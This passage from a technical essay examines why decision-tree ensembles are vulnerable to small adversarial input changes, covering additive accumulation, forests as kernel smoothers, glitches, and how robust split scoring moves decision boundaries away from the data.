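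Andriushchenko and Hein use this result to certify and train models, and draw no conclusion from it about the linear explanation. The parallel with $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ is therefore an inference, but a strongly supported one, because both formulas sum the damage that perturbing each feature can do and differ only in the form of the terms. The derivation requires only additivity, so the same formula holds for any additive model.

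### A score that falls without a slope

For example, an ensemble might have 100 stumps, one for each of 100 features. Each stump votes +0.01 if its feature is below 0.1 and −0.01 otherwise. An input has 70 features at 0.05 and 30 at 0.9, so its score is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4 and its label is positive.

An attacker who raises the 70 low features by 0.06 moves them all to 0.11. Their votes change sign and the score becomes −1.0, the lowest the ensemble can give. Raising them by 0.04 takes them only to 0.09 and leaves the score unchanged. The gradient is zero at the original input and at both altered inputs.

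Small effects add up here. Each crossing lowers the score by only 0.02, so the attacker has to push 21 features over their thresholds before the score turns negative. No small group of features determines the outcome, which matches Goodfellow and colleagues' description of linear models.

The gradient does not show this, but a finite-difference slope does. For each size of change, the table gives this slope, which is the fall in the score from the worst change of that size, divided by the size.

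| ℓ∞ size of the change | Worst score | Fall | Finite-difference slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 0.06 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 23.3 |
| 0.10 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.20 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 7 |

For a linear model, every row would show the same slope, $\|w\|_1$, so the gradient can predict the effect of a step of any size. The stump ensemble's slope describes only the step size at which it was measured and predicts little about others. For example, treating the slope of 28 measured at 0.05 as a gradient would predict that a step of 0.04 lowers the score by 1.12 and flips the decision, but that step has no effect.

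The example exaggerates this difference by placing all 70 features at the same distance from their thresholds. Suppose their values were instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. A step of size $\varepsilon$ would then move a fraction $10\varepsilon$ of them across their thresholds, and the score would fall by about $14\varepsilon$. For steps between about 0.01 and 0.1, the ensemble would behave almost exactly like a linear model with $\|w\|_1 = 14$, even though its gradient would still be zero. The decision would flip at a step of about 0.03.

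### Where the smallness comes from

In the first version of the example, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.05, the gap between each feature and its threshold. A single stump with the same gap has the same ℓ∞ distance, so the other 99 features don't help the attacker. In the second version, the typical gap is still 0.05, but the distance is only 0.03 because the attacker can change the prediction using just the features closest to their thresholds.

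The attacker gains more from this when the vote is closer. Suppose $n$ stumps on $n$ features have votes of equal size, and the votes for the right class outnumber the others by about $\sqrt{n}$, as they typically would if the votes were random. The attacker must then flip about $\sqrt{n}/2$ of the roughly $n/2$ favourable votes, a share of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the gaps between these features and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to $s$, the adversarial distance is about $s/\sqrt{n}$, or $s/10$ for 100 features and $s/28$ for 784.

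As features are added, a linear model whose terms mostly cancel becomes easier to fool at the same rate. If the majority is instead a fixed share of the votes, the distance does not depend on $n$, which again matches the linear case. These are calculations for an idealised ensemble, not measurements. They show that the argument from high dimension does not need proportional effects. The second premise of the argument from trees is therefore right about proportionality but, at least for stumps, wrong about additivity.

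Any step changes a linear model's score, however short it is, but a stump ensemble's decision cannot change until some feature crosses a threshold. The ensemble's adversarial distance is therefore at least the gap to the nearest threshold. Adding up small changes can make this distance smaller than the typical gap, but the distance cannot be small if all the thresholds are far away.

Published distances allow a rough test of how much adding up trained ensembles do. Let $r_\infty$ and $r_1$ be the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 distances of an input, and suppose its nearest adversarial example under ℓ∞ changes $m$ features. None of them moves by more than $r_\infty$, so the ℓ1 size of the change is at most $m \, r_\infty$. It must also be at least $r_1$. Therefore

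$$m \geq r_1 / r_\infty.$$

In the worked case this gives 1.05/0.05 = 21, the correct number. For a linear model the ratio is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_\infty$. It is 784 for the earlier model with equal weights and 4 for the model with four weights.

For the boosted trees that separate 2s from 6s, the average exact distances are 0.721 in ℓ1 and 0.064 in ℓ∞, a ratio of about 11. On average, the smallest ℓ∞ change therefore has to combine at least 11 pixels. On cod-rna and diabetes, where one feature makes up most of the smallest ℓ1 change, the ratio is below 2. Ratios of averages are only a rough guide to individual inputs, but small changes seem to combine in tree ensembles that classify images, though across far fewer features than in a linear model with evenly spread weights. On the two small datasets, the distances give little evidence that small changes need to combine.

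### Features that interact

Most tree ensembles are not additive. The four-leaf tree from the start gives the input $(0.29, 0.39)$ a score of −2. Raising $x_1$ alone to 0.30 changes the score to −1, and raising $x_2$ alone to 0.40 has no effect. If these effects added up, making both changes would raise the score by 1, but the score rises by 4, to +2. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, when crossing one threshold makes another irrelevant.

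An ensemble of deeper trees still sums the trees' outputs, though each output can depend on several features. A tree of depth 4 tests at most four features on the way to a leaf, and in an ensemble of hundreds of trees, each usually contributes a small part of the score. An attack therefore depends on whether the attacker can change the outputs of many trees at once, which may be difficult because trees that share features may require conflicting changes.

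Andriushchenko and Hein computed both the exact robust test error and an upper bound on it, which adds up the trees' separate worst cases. The two figures would be equal if the trees never conflicted, so the gap between them shows how often such conflicts matter.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Stumps | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes, 0.05 | 54.5 / 56.5 | 44.8 / 45.5 | 55.2 / 61.7 | 83.1 / 91.6 |
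| cod-rna, 0.025 | 42.8 / 44.9 | 37.0 / 39.2 | 41.6 / 47.1 | 49.0 / 61.3 |
| traffic signs 30 and 70, 0.031 | 53.7 / 53.7 | 29.4 / 29.7 | 31.4 / 32.6 | 40.0 / 40.9 |
| MNIST, 1 against 5, 0.3 | 85.4 / 85.4 | 88.5 / 99.0 | 90.7 / 96.0 | 92.6 / 94.5 |

Each cell gives the exact error and then the bound, both in percent, for models trained in the ordinary way. On diabetes the gap grows from 0.7 points at depth 2 to 8.5 at depth 8, and on cod-rna from 2.2 to 12.3. Deeper trees therefore conflict more often, but adding up the trees' separate worst cases still gives the right answer for most inputs. The test is fairly lenient because it checks only whether the total falls to zero, not how close it comes to the true worst score. It is also nearly uninformative on the digits, where the limit is so large that almost every input fails.

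The first column of the table, which covers stumps, is more relevant to the linear explanation. An ensemble of stumps cannot represent interactions between features, yet on most of these datasets stumps are roughly as easy to fool as trees of depth 4. On the two speed-limit signs they are considerably easier to fool, with a robust test error of 53.7 percent against 31.4 percent, although their ordinary error is lower. Boosted trees can therefore be vulnerable without interactions, since a purely additive model made of steps has the same weakness. Interactions may well add to the vulnerability of some models. On diabetes, trees of depth 8 have a robust test error of 83.1 percent, much higher than that of any shallower ensemble, while their accuracy on unaltered inputs is about the same.

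### Forests as smoothers

Random forests average their trees, and statisticians have long studied this averaging as a form of smoothing. Lin and Jeon (2006), in *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors*, showed that a forest can be treated as a weighted nearest-neighbour method, which classifies an input by a weighted vote of nearby training examples. According to the teaching page *forest weights*, a training example's weight is essentially the share of trees in which it lands in the same leaf as the input.

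This share is also a measure of similarity between two inputs $x$ and $z$:

$$K(x, z) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} 1\left(x \text{ and } z \text{ fall in the same leaf of tree } t\right).$$

Statisticians call such a function a kernel, and kernel regression predicts a value by averaging the training labels with weights proportional to $K$. Scornet (2015), in *Random forests and kernel methods*, proved that a slight change to the definition of forests makes them exactly kernel methods. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) traces the idea to Breiman's work in 2000. According to *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018), forests that predict a number are closely related to kernel regression, and the shape of their kernel depends on the forest's settings. Fernández-González, Bielza and Larrañaga (2019), in *Random Forests for Regression as a Weighted Sum of k-Potential Nearest Neighbors*,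 derived an upper bound on the weight a forest can give to a single training example.

This work suggests how a forest could resemble a smooth function at a coarse scale, though none of it is about adversarial examples. Suppose 80 trees each vote −1 or +1 by testing the same feature against their own thresholds, which random sampling has spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. When the feature rises from 0.45 to 0.46, about four trees change their vote and the average rises by 0.1. When it rises from 0.4 to 0.6, all 80 change and the average rises by 2. The finite-difference slope is 10 in both cases, even though the gradient is zero wherever it exists. With a single tree, the whole rise of 2 would happen at one threshold.

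A forest like this is close to linear over a range of step sizes. The steps must be longer than the gaps between thresholds, so that the jumps average out, but short enough that the overall trend stays straight. Within that range, the linear explanation could apply almost unchanged, with the finite-difference slope in place of the gradient. The success of attacks on smoothed copies of tree ensembles is consistent with this.

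It is an open question whether real adversarial examples fall within that range. The forest that Devos and colleagues trained to tell 2s from 4s had a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.0098, which may be too short for the jumps to average out. A researcher could settle this for a given forest by tracking the score from an input to its nearest adversarial example. If linear accumulation is responsible, the score should fall in many small steps at a fairly steady rate, rather than mostly in a few large jumps.

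Smoothing alone does not make a model robust, because a smooth function can still be steep. The RBF-SVM is also a kernel method, and it seemed the hardest model to fool in the comparison by Kantchelian and colleagues, while the forest was among the easiest. An RBF kernel treats all pixels alike, whereas a forest's kernel depends on where the trees split. The forest's kernel can therefore drop sharply when a heavily used feature changes slightly, and it is unaffected by a feature that no tree tests.

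### Where nothing adds up

A defender of the necessity reading could restate it as the claim that a model must add up small changes to be vulnerable, whether or not it is linear. This differs from the hypothesis that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, since it no longer involves gradients. It would be consistent with the vulnerability of boosted stumps and perhaps of most ensembles that classify images.

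Single trees are harder to explain by the adding up of small changes, because a tree outputs the value of one leaf and sums nothing. An attacker may need to change several features to reach a leaf with the opposite label, but the distances for the diabetes dataset suggest that one is often enough. Single trees still had small adversarial distances on several datasets, though overlap between the classes may explain part of this.

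Boosted trees on datasets with few features raise the same problem for the restated hypothesis when the smallest adversarial change is mostly a small shift in one feature. That shift may still change the outputs of several trees that test the feature, and these changes may add up. But the attacker is then exploiting a steep part of the model's response to one feature and gains nothing from high dimension.

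### Glitches

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, studied failures that no linear model can have. They call it a glitch when a steady rise in one feature makes the output change abruptly and then change back. Their example is an admissions model that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in one feature, with $x$ between the other two and a score at $x$ that is either lower or higher than both. Its magnitude is

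$$\frac{\min\left\{|f(x) - f(x^-)|, \; |f(x) - f(x^+)|\right\}}{|x^+ - x^-|}.$$

This is a kind of finite-difference slope, but it requires the score to move one way and then back. A linear model's score always moves in the same direction as a feature rises, so its glitches all have magnitude zero. The same is true of any model that is monotonic in each feature.

The proof of a related result shows that if a score can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, no glitch has a magnitude above $L/2$. This is because the glitch's middle point divides the interval in two, and the shorter part is at most half the length, so the score can change over it by at most $L/2$ times the whole length. Tree ensembles have no such limit because their scores jump.

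Chandra and colleagues state that a glitch needs two different trees with thresholds on the same feature. They prove only that it needs two thresholds, which can both be in one tree. For example, a tree that outputs −1 below 0.50, +1 from 0.50 to 0.51 and −1 above that has a glitch without any summing across trees. Inputs of the negative class just below 0.50 are close to a narrow strip with the wrong label. This resembles the pockets that Szegedy's group once suspected in neural networks.

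Glitches are common in trained models. Chandra and colleagues found cases where the decision flips and then flips back in all 8 features of an ordinary diabetes model, 12 of 22 features for ijcnn1 and 98 of 99 for webspam. But their search used a minimum magnitude of only 0.001, so the counts may include slow reversals over long distances.

A second search looked only near test inputs, so it is more relevant to adversarial examples. For the ordinary ijcnn1 model, Chandra and colleagues sampled 2,200 test inputs and found 396 violations of robustness within a distance of 0.004, but only 31 glitches. For an ordinary webspam model, they found 125 violations and 72 glitches. Most of the small changes that fooled the ijcnn1 model therefore seem to have crossed a boundary beyond which the output stays changed for at least a short distance. On webspam, narrow reversals may account for a large share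 of the violations.

Their most striking example comes from a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant. As the average number of concave points in the cells' outlines rises, the predicted risk drops suddenly and then recovers, although more concave points usually mean a higher risk. Three oncologists confirmed that this behaviour is anomalous. But the solver also chose the values of the other features, and it set the standard error of the cell radius to −0.6. A standard error cannot be negative, so no patient could have these measurements. The glitch shows a flaw in the function the trees learned, but it does not show that a small change to a real patient's data would produce an error.

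Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not tested this. Devos and colleagues found that adversarial examples activate unusual combinations of leaves, which is consistent with that suspicion.

### Relying on a few features

Relying on a few features could also make a model easy to fool. This would explain why the linear model with the ℓ1 penalty is brittle, and one reviewer of the paper by Kantchelian and colleagues suspected that the boosted trees had the same problem. The same reviewer thought the RBF-SVM was hard to fool because it compares whole images and so spreads its weight over all the pixels.

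Reliance on few features can explain why an attacker succeeds by changing a few pixels, or by making changes with a small total, but it does not explain small ℓ∞ distances. In the earlier pair of linear models, concentrated weight reduced the ℓ1 distance but increased the ℓ∞ distance. The trees, however, were the easiest models to fool in the ℓ∞ norm too. In trees, a small change to a heavily used feature also has no effect unless the feature's value is close to a threshold, however many trees test it.

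The RBF-SVM partly fits the reviewer's account. Its score is a weighted sum of terms of the form $e^{-\gamma \|x - z\|^2}$, where $z$ is a training image, and Kantchelian and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.04$. Turning one pixel from white to black changes the squared distance by at most 1, and so changes each term by at most about 4 percent. In a boosted ensemble, the same pixel may change the active leaf in every tree that tests it. This explains why few-pixel attacks are harder on the RBF-SVM, although its total score can change by more than 4 percent because terms with opposite signs partly cancel.

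But the RBF-SVM also differs from the trees in having no jumps, so a tiny change to a pixel has a tiny effect whatever the pixel's starting value. The linear model with the ℓ2 penalty also has no jumps and spreads its weight fairly evenly, yet it was easier to fool than the RBF-SVM. An even spread is evidently not enough to produce that much resistance, if the resistance is real. It may not be, because the distances reported for the RBF-SVM are only upper bounds.

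An experiment on boosted trees separates few-pixel attacks from attacks that make small changes. Kantchelian and colleagues trained an ensemble on digits in which an attack had altered up to 28 pixels. To fool the new model, an attacker had to change more pixels than for any other model in the comparison. Under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, however, it was significantly easier to fool than the ordinary boosted trees. (This is the model on which the exact solver did not finish, so its true distances may be even smaller.)

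The training probably made the model use more pixels, though Kantchelian and colleagues did not measure this. If so, the accumulation argument predicts the smaller ℓ∞ distance, because small changes can add up across more features. The smaller ℓ1 distance is harder to explain, because spreading a linear model's weight across more features increases its ℓ1 distance. The new trees must therefore have changed in some other way too. Their thresholds may have moved closer to the pixel values.

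Ordinary boosted trees also probably use more than a handful of features. Chandra and colleagues tested a model with 1,000 trees of depth 4, the same size as the model that separates 2s from 6s, and they list it as having 357 features. The images have 784 pixels, so 357 is presumably the number of pixels that the trees test. The count doesn't measure how evenly the trees use those pixels, so a small group of pixels could still dominate the score.

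Traffic signs provide the clearest case against the account as a complete explanation. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees to distinguish speed-limit-100 signs from roadworks signs. Each image has 3,072 features, but the trees relied mainly on a few pixels and ignored almost all the others. They still misclassified only 0.9 percent of the ordinary test images, and their exact robust test error for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 (0.031) was 6.0 percent. For the other 94 percent of images, no change of that size could cause a misclassification by trees that used very little of the picture.

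By contrast, most of the digits that Andriushchenko and Hein show for ordinary boosted trees needed a change of 0.02 or less. Most pixels in the digits are at or near 0 or 1, while photographs of signs have many intermediate values, so the trees' thresholds may lie in different places relative to the data. That would explain the difference even if both models relied on equally few pixels.

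## Boundary proximity: why learned boundaries lie close to the data

Training may place the decision boundary closer to the data than the task requires. Explaining adversarial examples this way risks being circular, because the boundary is where the decision changes, so an input's adversarial distance is its distance to the boundary.

The account therefore needs to identify what causes training to put the boundary close to the data. It also needs evidence that a more distant boundary would classify ordinary inputs about as well. Researchers can test both claims by changing the supposed cause while keeping the data and the type of model fixed.

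### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed one such cause for linear classifiers. Real images fill only a thin part of the input space because most arrangements of pixels never occur. A boundary can cut this part cleanly in two and still run close alongside it.

Suppose the first of two features is always near −1 in one class and near +1 in the other, while the second always stays within 0.001 of zero. The boundary $x_1 = 0$ separates the classes and lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the point $(1, 0)$. The tilted boundary $x_1 + 10x_2 = 0$ gives the same decisions on all such data, since $10x_2$ never exceeds 0.01 in size, but it lies only about 0.1 from $(1, 0)$. An attacker can reach it by changing the second feature by about 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 limit on its size in the data. In many dimensions, a random change would rarely point in that direction, so ordinary testing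 does not reveal the problem.

Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of tilting the decision boundary for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes only 0.2 percent of the decisions, but it reduces the typical distance from an input to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16.

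The geometry explains how a boundary can tilt with almost no loss of accuracy, but not why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They took their images with a noisy left half and a plain right half, and replaced 5 percent of the images with pure noise. A support vector machine that was allowed to misclassify some training images deviated by 3 degrees from the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average. One that had to fit every training image deviated by 87 degrees, and an invisible change to an image could make it misclassify that image.

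On handwritten 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty on large weights raised the tilt angle from 4 to 83 degrees. If the boundary passes midway between the two class averages, this brings the boundary about eight times closer to each average. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty, so tilting improved accuracy up to that point. Further tilting was needless because the classifier was only fitting noise.

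A boundary can also tilt without overfitting. Tanay and Griffin also rescaled the images before training to vary equally in every direction, and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. The resulting classifier was slightly more accurate than before, yet changes of around $10^{-18}$ could fool it. The penalty still limited the weights but no longer measured distance in pixels.

Tilting does not apply directly to trees, because the boundary of a single split is perpendicular to one feature's axis and cannot turn. A tree also cannot split on a low-variance combination of features, such as the difference between neighbouring pixels, though many splits together can approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. The closest counterpart is a split on a feature that barely varies. Deep in a tree, where few training examples remain, such a feature may happen to separate them, and the boundary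 lies very close to all of them.

If this kind of overfitting were the main cause, shallow trees should be much harder to fool. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, found that deeper forests tended to be more fragile on three datasets, with no clear pattern on a fourth. But *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* reports that on MNIST, ordinary boosted trees were far less robust than specially trained ones, whatever the depth or number of trees. Overfitting may contribute, but there is a more direct reason why tree boundaries lie close to the data.

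### A split score that ignores distance

A learning algorithm compares splits by counting the labels on each side of the threshold, regardless of how far the examples lie from it. Dividing every value of a feature by ten would make distances along that feature ten times smaller, but the algorithm would still split the training examples in the same way.

The ten points below show the consequence. They reproduce the accuracies in an illustration from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*.

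| Label | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| $x_2$ | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Splitting at $x_2 = 0.5$ classifies eight of the ten points correctly and reduces the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.32, while splitting at $x_1 = 0.5$ classifies seven correctly and reduces it to 0.42. An ordinary tree therefore splits on $x_2$. But every point lies within 0.08 of that threshold, so an attacker who can move each feature by 0.1 can make the tree misclassify all ten. The same attacker cannot move any point across $x_1 = 0.5$, so a tree that splits there keeps its accuracy of 0.7. The paper calls a feature like $x_1$ robust and one like $x_2$ non-robust.

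The score can also lead to a bad threshold on a good feature. Suppose a node holds fifty 6s whose value at some pixel is 0, and fifty 2s, of which 49 have the value 1 and one has the value 0.02. A threshold of 0.01 separates the digits perfectly, while a threshold of 0.51 puts one 2 on the wrong side. The algorithm therefore picks 0.01, which leaves all fifty 6s at a distance of 0.01 from the boundary instead of 0.51.

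Trained models contain many thresholds of this kind. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the thresholds of boosted trees that distinguish 2s from 6s in MNIST. More than 80 percent of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and the ordinary trees often split very close to those two values. The trees they trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 almost always split between 0.3 and 0.7.

Boosting does not correct this. XGBoost scores a split using sums of the loss derivatives on each side instead of label counts, and these sums don't depend on distance either. The loss depends only on the scores of the training examples. Boosting can keep raising those scores long after every example is correctly classified, but an example with a score of +5 may still lie beside a box with a score of −5.

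### Scoring the worst case

The robust split in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* changes only the way the algorithm scores a split. Let $S(j, \eta)$ be the ordinary score for splitting feature $j$ at threshold $\eta$, with higher values better. The robust score is the lowest value that $S$ can take if an attacker moves every training example by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$RS(j, \eta) = \min_{\|x'_i - x_i\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon \text{ for all } i} S(j, \eta; \, x'_1, \dots, x'_N).$$

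The attacker can put each example within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold on either side, but can't move the others across it. The algorithm then chooses the feature and threshold with the highest $RS$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ten points give these results:

| Split | Accuracy | Fall in impurity | Worst-case accuracy | Worst-case fall in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ at 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
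| $x_1$ at 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.08 |

For $x_2$, the attacker can push all ten points to the same side, so the split separates nothing. The split on $x_1$ therefore has the better robust score. In the pixel example with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the threshold of 0.51 scores better because no example lies within 0.3 of it.

Computing the robust score exactly takes too long, because ten ambiguous points allow 1,024 arrangements and the algorithm has to repeat the calculation for every candidate threshold. For single trees, the paper proves that the attacker lowers the score by bringing the fractions of each class that fall on the left closer together, and it uses a fast procedure based on this fact. For boosted trees, the algorithm tries four arrangements: leaving the ambiguous points where they are, moving them all left, moving them all right, and swapping their sides. It then approximates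 the true minimum with the lowest of the four scores.

Andriushchenko and Hein's method accounts for the whole ensemble. When they add a tree, they compute the worst score that each earlier tree can give each training example within the permitted change. They then fit the new tree to reduce an upper bound on the ensemble's worst-case loss, which they compute by adding up the trees' separate worst scores.

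### The same trees with a different split

Robust training serves as a controlled experiment on why learned boundaries lie close to the data. The data and model type stay the same, and the models are still piecewise constant, with zero gradient almost everywhere. The main change is that the algorithm now considers distance when it chooses a split.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* reports larger average ℓ∞ distances for boosted trees on all eleven datasets tested. Results for six of these datasets appear below.

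| Dataset | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits (upper bounds) | 0.072 | 0.373 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Fashion-MNIST (upper bounds) | 0.049 | 0.156 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 (exact) | 0.064 | 0.315 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| breast-cancer (exact) | 0.201 | 0.406 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| ijcnn1 (exact) | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
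| cod-rna (exact) | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.965 | 0.880 |

The ten-digit comparison is the cleanest, because both models had 200 trees of depth 8 and the same accuracy. Its distances are only upper bounds, so the attack might have had more trouble with the robust trees. But the exact distances for 2s and 6s grew almost fivefold, so this can't be the full explanation. Zhang and colleagues' exact distances for similar ten-digit models differ by a factor of 19, so the upper bounds may understate the gain. For 2s and 6s and for cod-rna, the robust trees were deeper than the ordinary ones, because robust trees sometimes need more depth to reach comparable accuracy.

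A distance of 0.373 is near the limit for these images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a uniformly grey image of value 0.5 is within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 of every digit. A classifier must give that grey image some label, so any digit it puts in a different class has an adversarial distance of at most 0.5.

On these digits, then, most of the boundary's closeness to the data was unnecessary. It came from the choice of features and thresholds, since the images, the number of pixels and the use of step functions all stayed the same.

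The same holds for single trees, which don't sum small changes. On ionosphere, the robust split raised a single tree's average exact distance from 0.096 to 0.358 and its accuracy from 0.929 to 0.986. The accuracy gain amounts to only four of the 70 test inputs, but there is no sign that the robust split reduced accuracy. It also raised the exact distance of random forests on 2s and 6s from 0.121 to 0.341, with nearly the same accuracy.

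### Needless closeness and overlapping classes

On cod-rna, by contrast, the distance increased by only 0.02, and accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points. Moving a boundary away from the data should reduce accuracy only slightly if the boundary was needlessly close, but much more if the classes themselves are close together.

If two inputs with different true labels lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, their midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of both. A classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so it cannot label both inputs correctly and also be robust to changes of up to $\varepsilon$ on both. When a dataset contains many such pairs, no training method can make the model robust without losing accuracy.

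Classes can be close without overlapping. Ordinary trees classify 96.5 percent of cod-rna inputs correctly, so the two classes are very unlikely to occupy the same region. A narrow gap more likely separates them. The classes in the diabetes dataset may overlap, since accuracy there is below 80 percent.

A loss of accuracy can also come from a poor training method. For cod-rna, *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* used $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which is large compared with the distances the trees achieved, so the algorithm may have rejected many useful splits. Andriushchenko and Hein compared methods on this dataset with changes limited to 0.025. Ordinary trees had a test error of 3.4 percent, but changes within the limit could make them fail on more than a third of the test inputs. With the robust split, the test error was 10.2 percent and the robust test error was 24.2 percent.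 Andriushchenko and Hein's own method reduced these to 6.9 and 21.3 percent. Their method therefore avoided about half of the lost accuracy, but it still had twice the test error of ordinary trees and left many inputs close to the boundary.

Their results on other datasets show the same range. Each cell gives the test error and then the exact robust test error, in percent.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary trees | Robust split | Andriushchenko and Hein |
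|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer, 0.3 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6, 0.3 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 0.5 / 6.9 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
| sandals against sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7 / 99.8 | 3.1 / 13.2 | 3.6 / 8.0 |
| diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 35.7 |

On the breast-cancer and digits datasets, the robust split removes nearly all the vulnerability with almost no loss of accuracy. On diabetes, it removes some of the vulnerability without reducing accuracy, but removing more reduces accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein report, however, that boosted trees generally lose accuracy as $\varepsilon$ increases.

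The evidence on HIGGS is mixed. Robust training raised the upper bound on the distance to the boundary only from 0.014 to 0.022 and reduced accuracy from 0.760 to 0.709, which suggests that the classes overlap. But the adversarial examples were far closer to the inputs than training examples of the other class were, which suggests that the boundary is closer to the data than it needs to be. Each explanation may hold for different inputs, and an average distance doesn't show which inputs those are.

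Gerlach and colleagues extended the comparison to larger tabular datasets from finance and software. They tuned each method's settings for both accuracy and robustness, and computed accuracy under attack with an exact solver. Groot is a later, faster method that also scores splits by their worst case. Each cell gives median accuracy without an attack, then with one.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary forest | Groot forest |
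|---|---|---|---|
| CIS Fraud (card fraud) | 0.00015 | 0.77 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.76 |
| MS Malware | 0.007 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Adult (income) | 0.0033 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.84 |

The fraud data look like an extreme case of a boundary lying needlessly close to the data. Changes of less than 0.02% of a feature's range ruin the ordinary forest, and a different way of choosing splits removes this weakness without any loss of accuracy. But the robust models may instead have drifted towards always predicting the more common class. A model that does this is perfectly robust, because its decision never changes, and it can still be fairly accurate. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their boosted trees drifted this way on the fraud data. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the robust models did too, but a separate error rate for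 each class would.

The ordinary forest's vulnerability also depends on its settings, which can evidently make a large difference even between forests trained on the same data. Gerlach and colleagues chose the limit so that an attack would flip about 10 percent of a forest's correct decisions, but in the final comparison, which used separately tuned forests, it flipped 87 percent.

### Certified errors

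Andriushchenko and Hein also used their upper bound on robust test error as a certified error, to compare their trees with convolutional networks that other researchers had trained to have similar guarantees. The table lists the network with the lowest certified error in their comparison. Each cell gives the ordinary error, then the certified error.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Boosted trees | Best certified network |
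|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.7% / 12.5% | 1.7% / 8.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 14.2% / 23.2% | 14.5% / 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 58.5% / 74.7% | 50.5% / 68.0% |

Kantchelian and colleagues found ordinary trees to be the easiest models to fool. In Andriushchenko and Hein's comparison, trees do better than the best certified network on one dataset and come fairly close on the other two. The trees' earlier ranking was therefore due in large part to ordinary training and is not a fixed property of step functions. The comparison favours the trees somewhat, because the training that gives a network a guarantee often greatly reduces its accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein suggest that this training constrains the networks too heavily.

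Most of the 74.7 percent for CIFAR-10 is ordinary error, since the trees misclassify 58.5 percent of the unaltered photographs. Among the photographs they classify correctly, the certificate fails for about 39 percent, compared with about 10 percent of correctly classified digits. Trees that test single pixels are poorly suited to photographs, so this result cannot show whether a better model would also need a boundary so close to the data.

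### Training on altered examples

If boundaries lie close to the data because splitting ignores distance, another remedy is to keep the same score but add altered copies of the training examples. These copies surround each original, so a threshold too close to the data puts some of them on the wrong side. The label counts then depend partly on distance.

Kantchelian and colleagues used a version of this, adversarial boosting, to train the ensemble that resisted few-pixel attacks but became easier to fool with attacks measured in the other norms. At each round, they attacked the current ensemble and added the altered digits to the training data for the next tree. The hardened ensemble made slightly fewer errors on ordinary digits, 0.20 percent compared with 0.25 percent.

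*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* suggests that the order of training caused the poor result. The first trees are never trained on examples made against the finished ensemble, and boosting does not revise them, so their weaknesses remain. A network avoids this problem because training keeps adjusting all its weights. This may explain why the hardening failed to improve robustness in the other norms, but not why robustness got worse.

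The choice of attack is probably more important. Kantchelian and colleagues' attack limited the number of altered pixels but let each one change by any amount. Few of those pixels would have stopped just beyond a threshold of 0.01, so the attack's examples did little to keep the trees from using one. By contrast, the robust split with an ℓ∞ limit also improved robustness in the other norms. For 2s and 6s, the average exact ℓ2 distance rose from 0.182 to 0.781 and the ℓ1 distance from 0.721 to 1.843.

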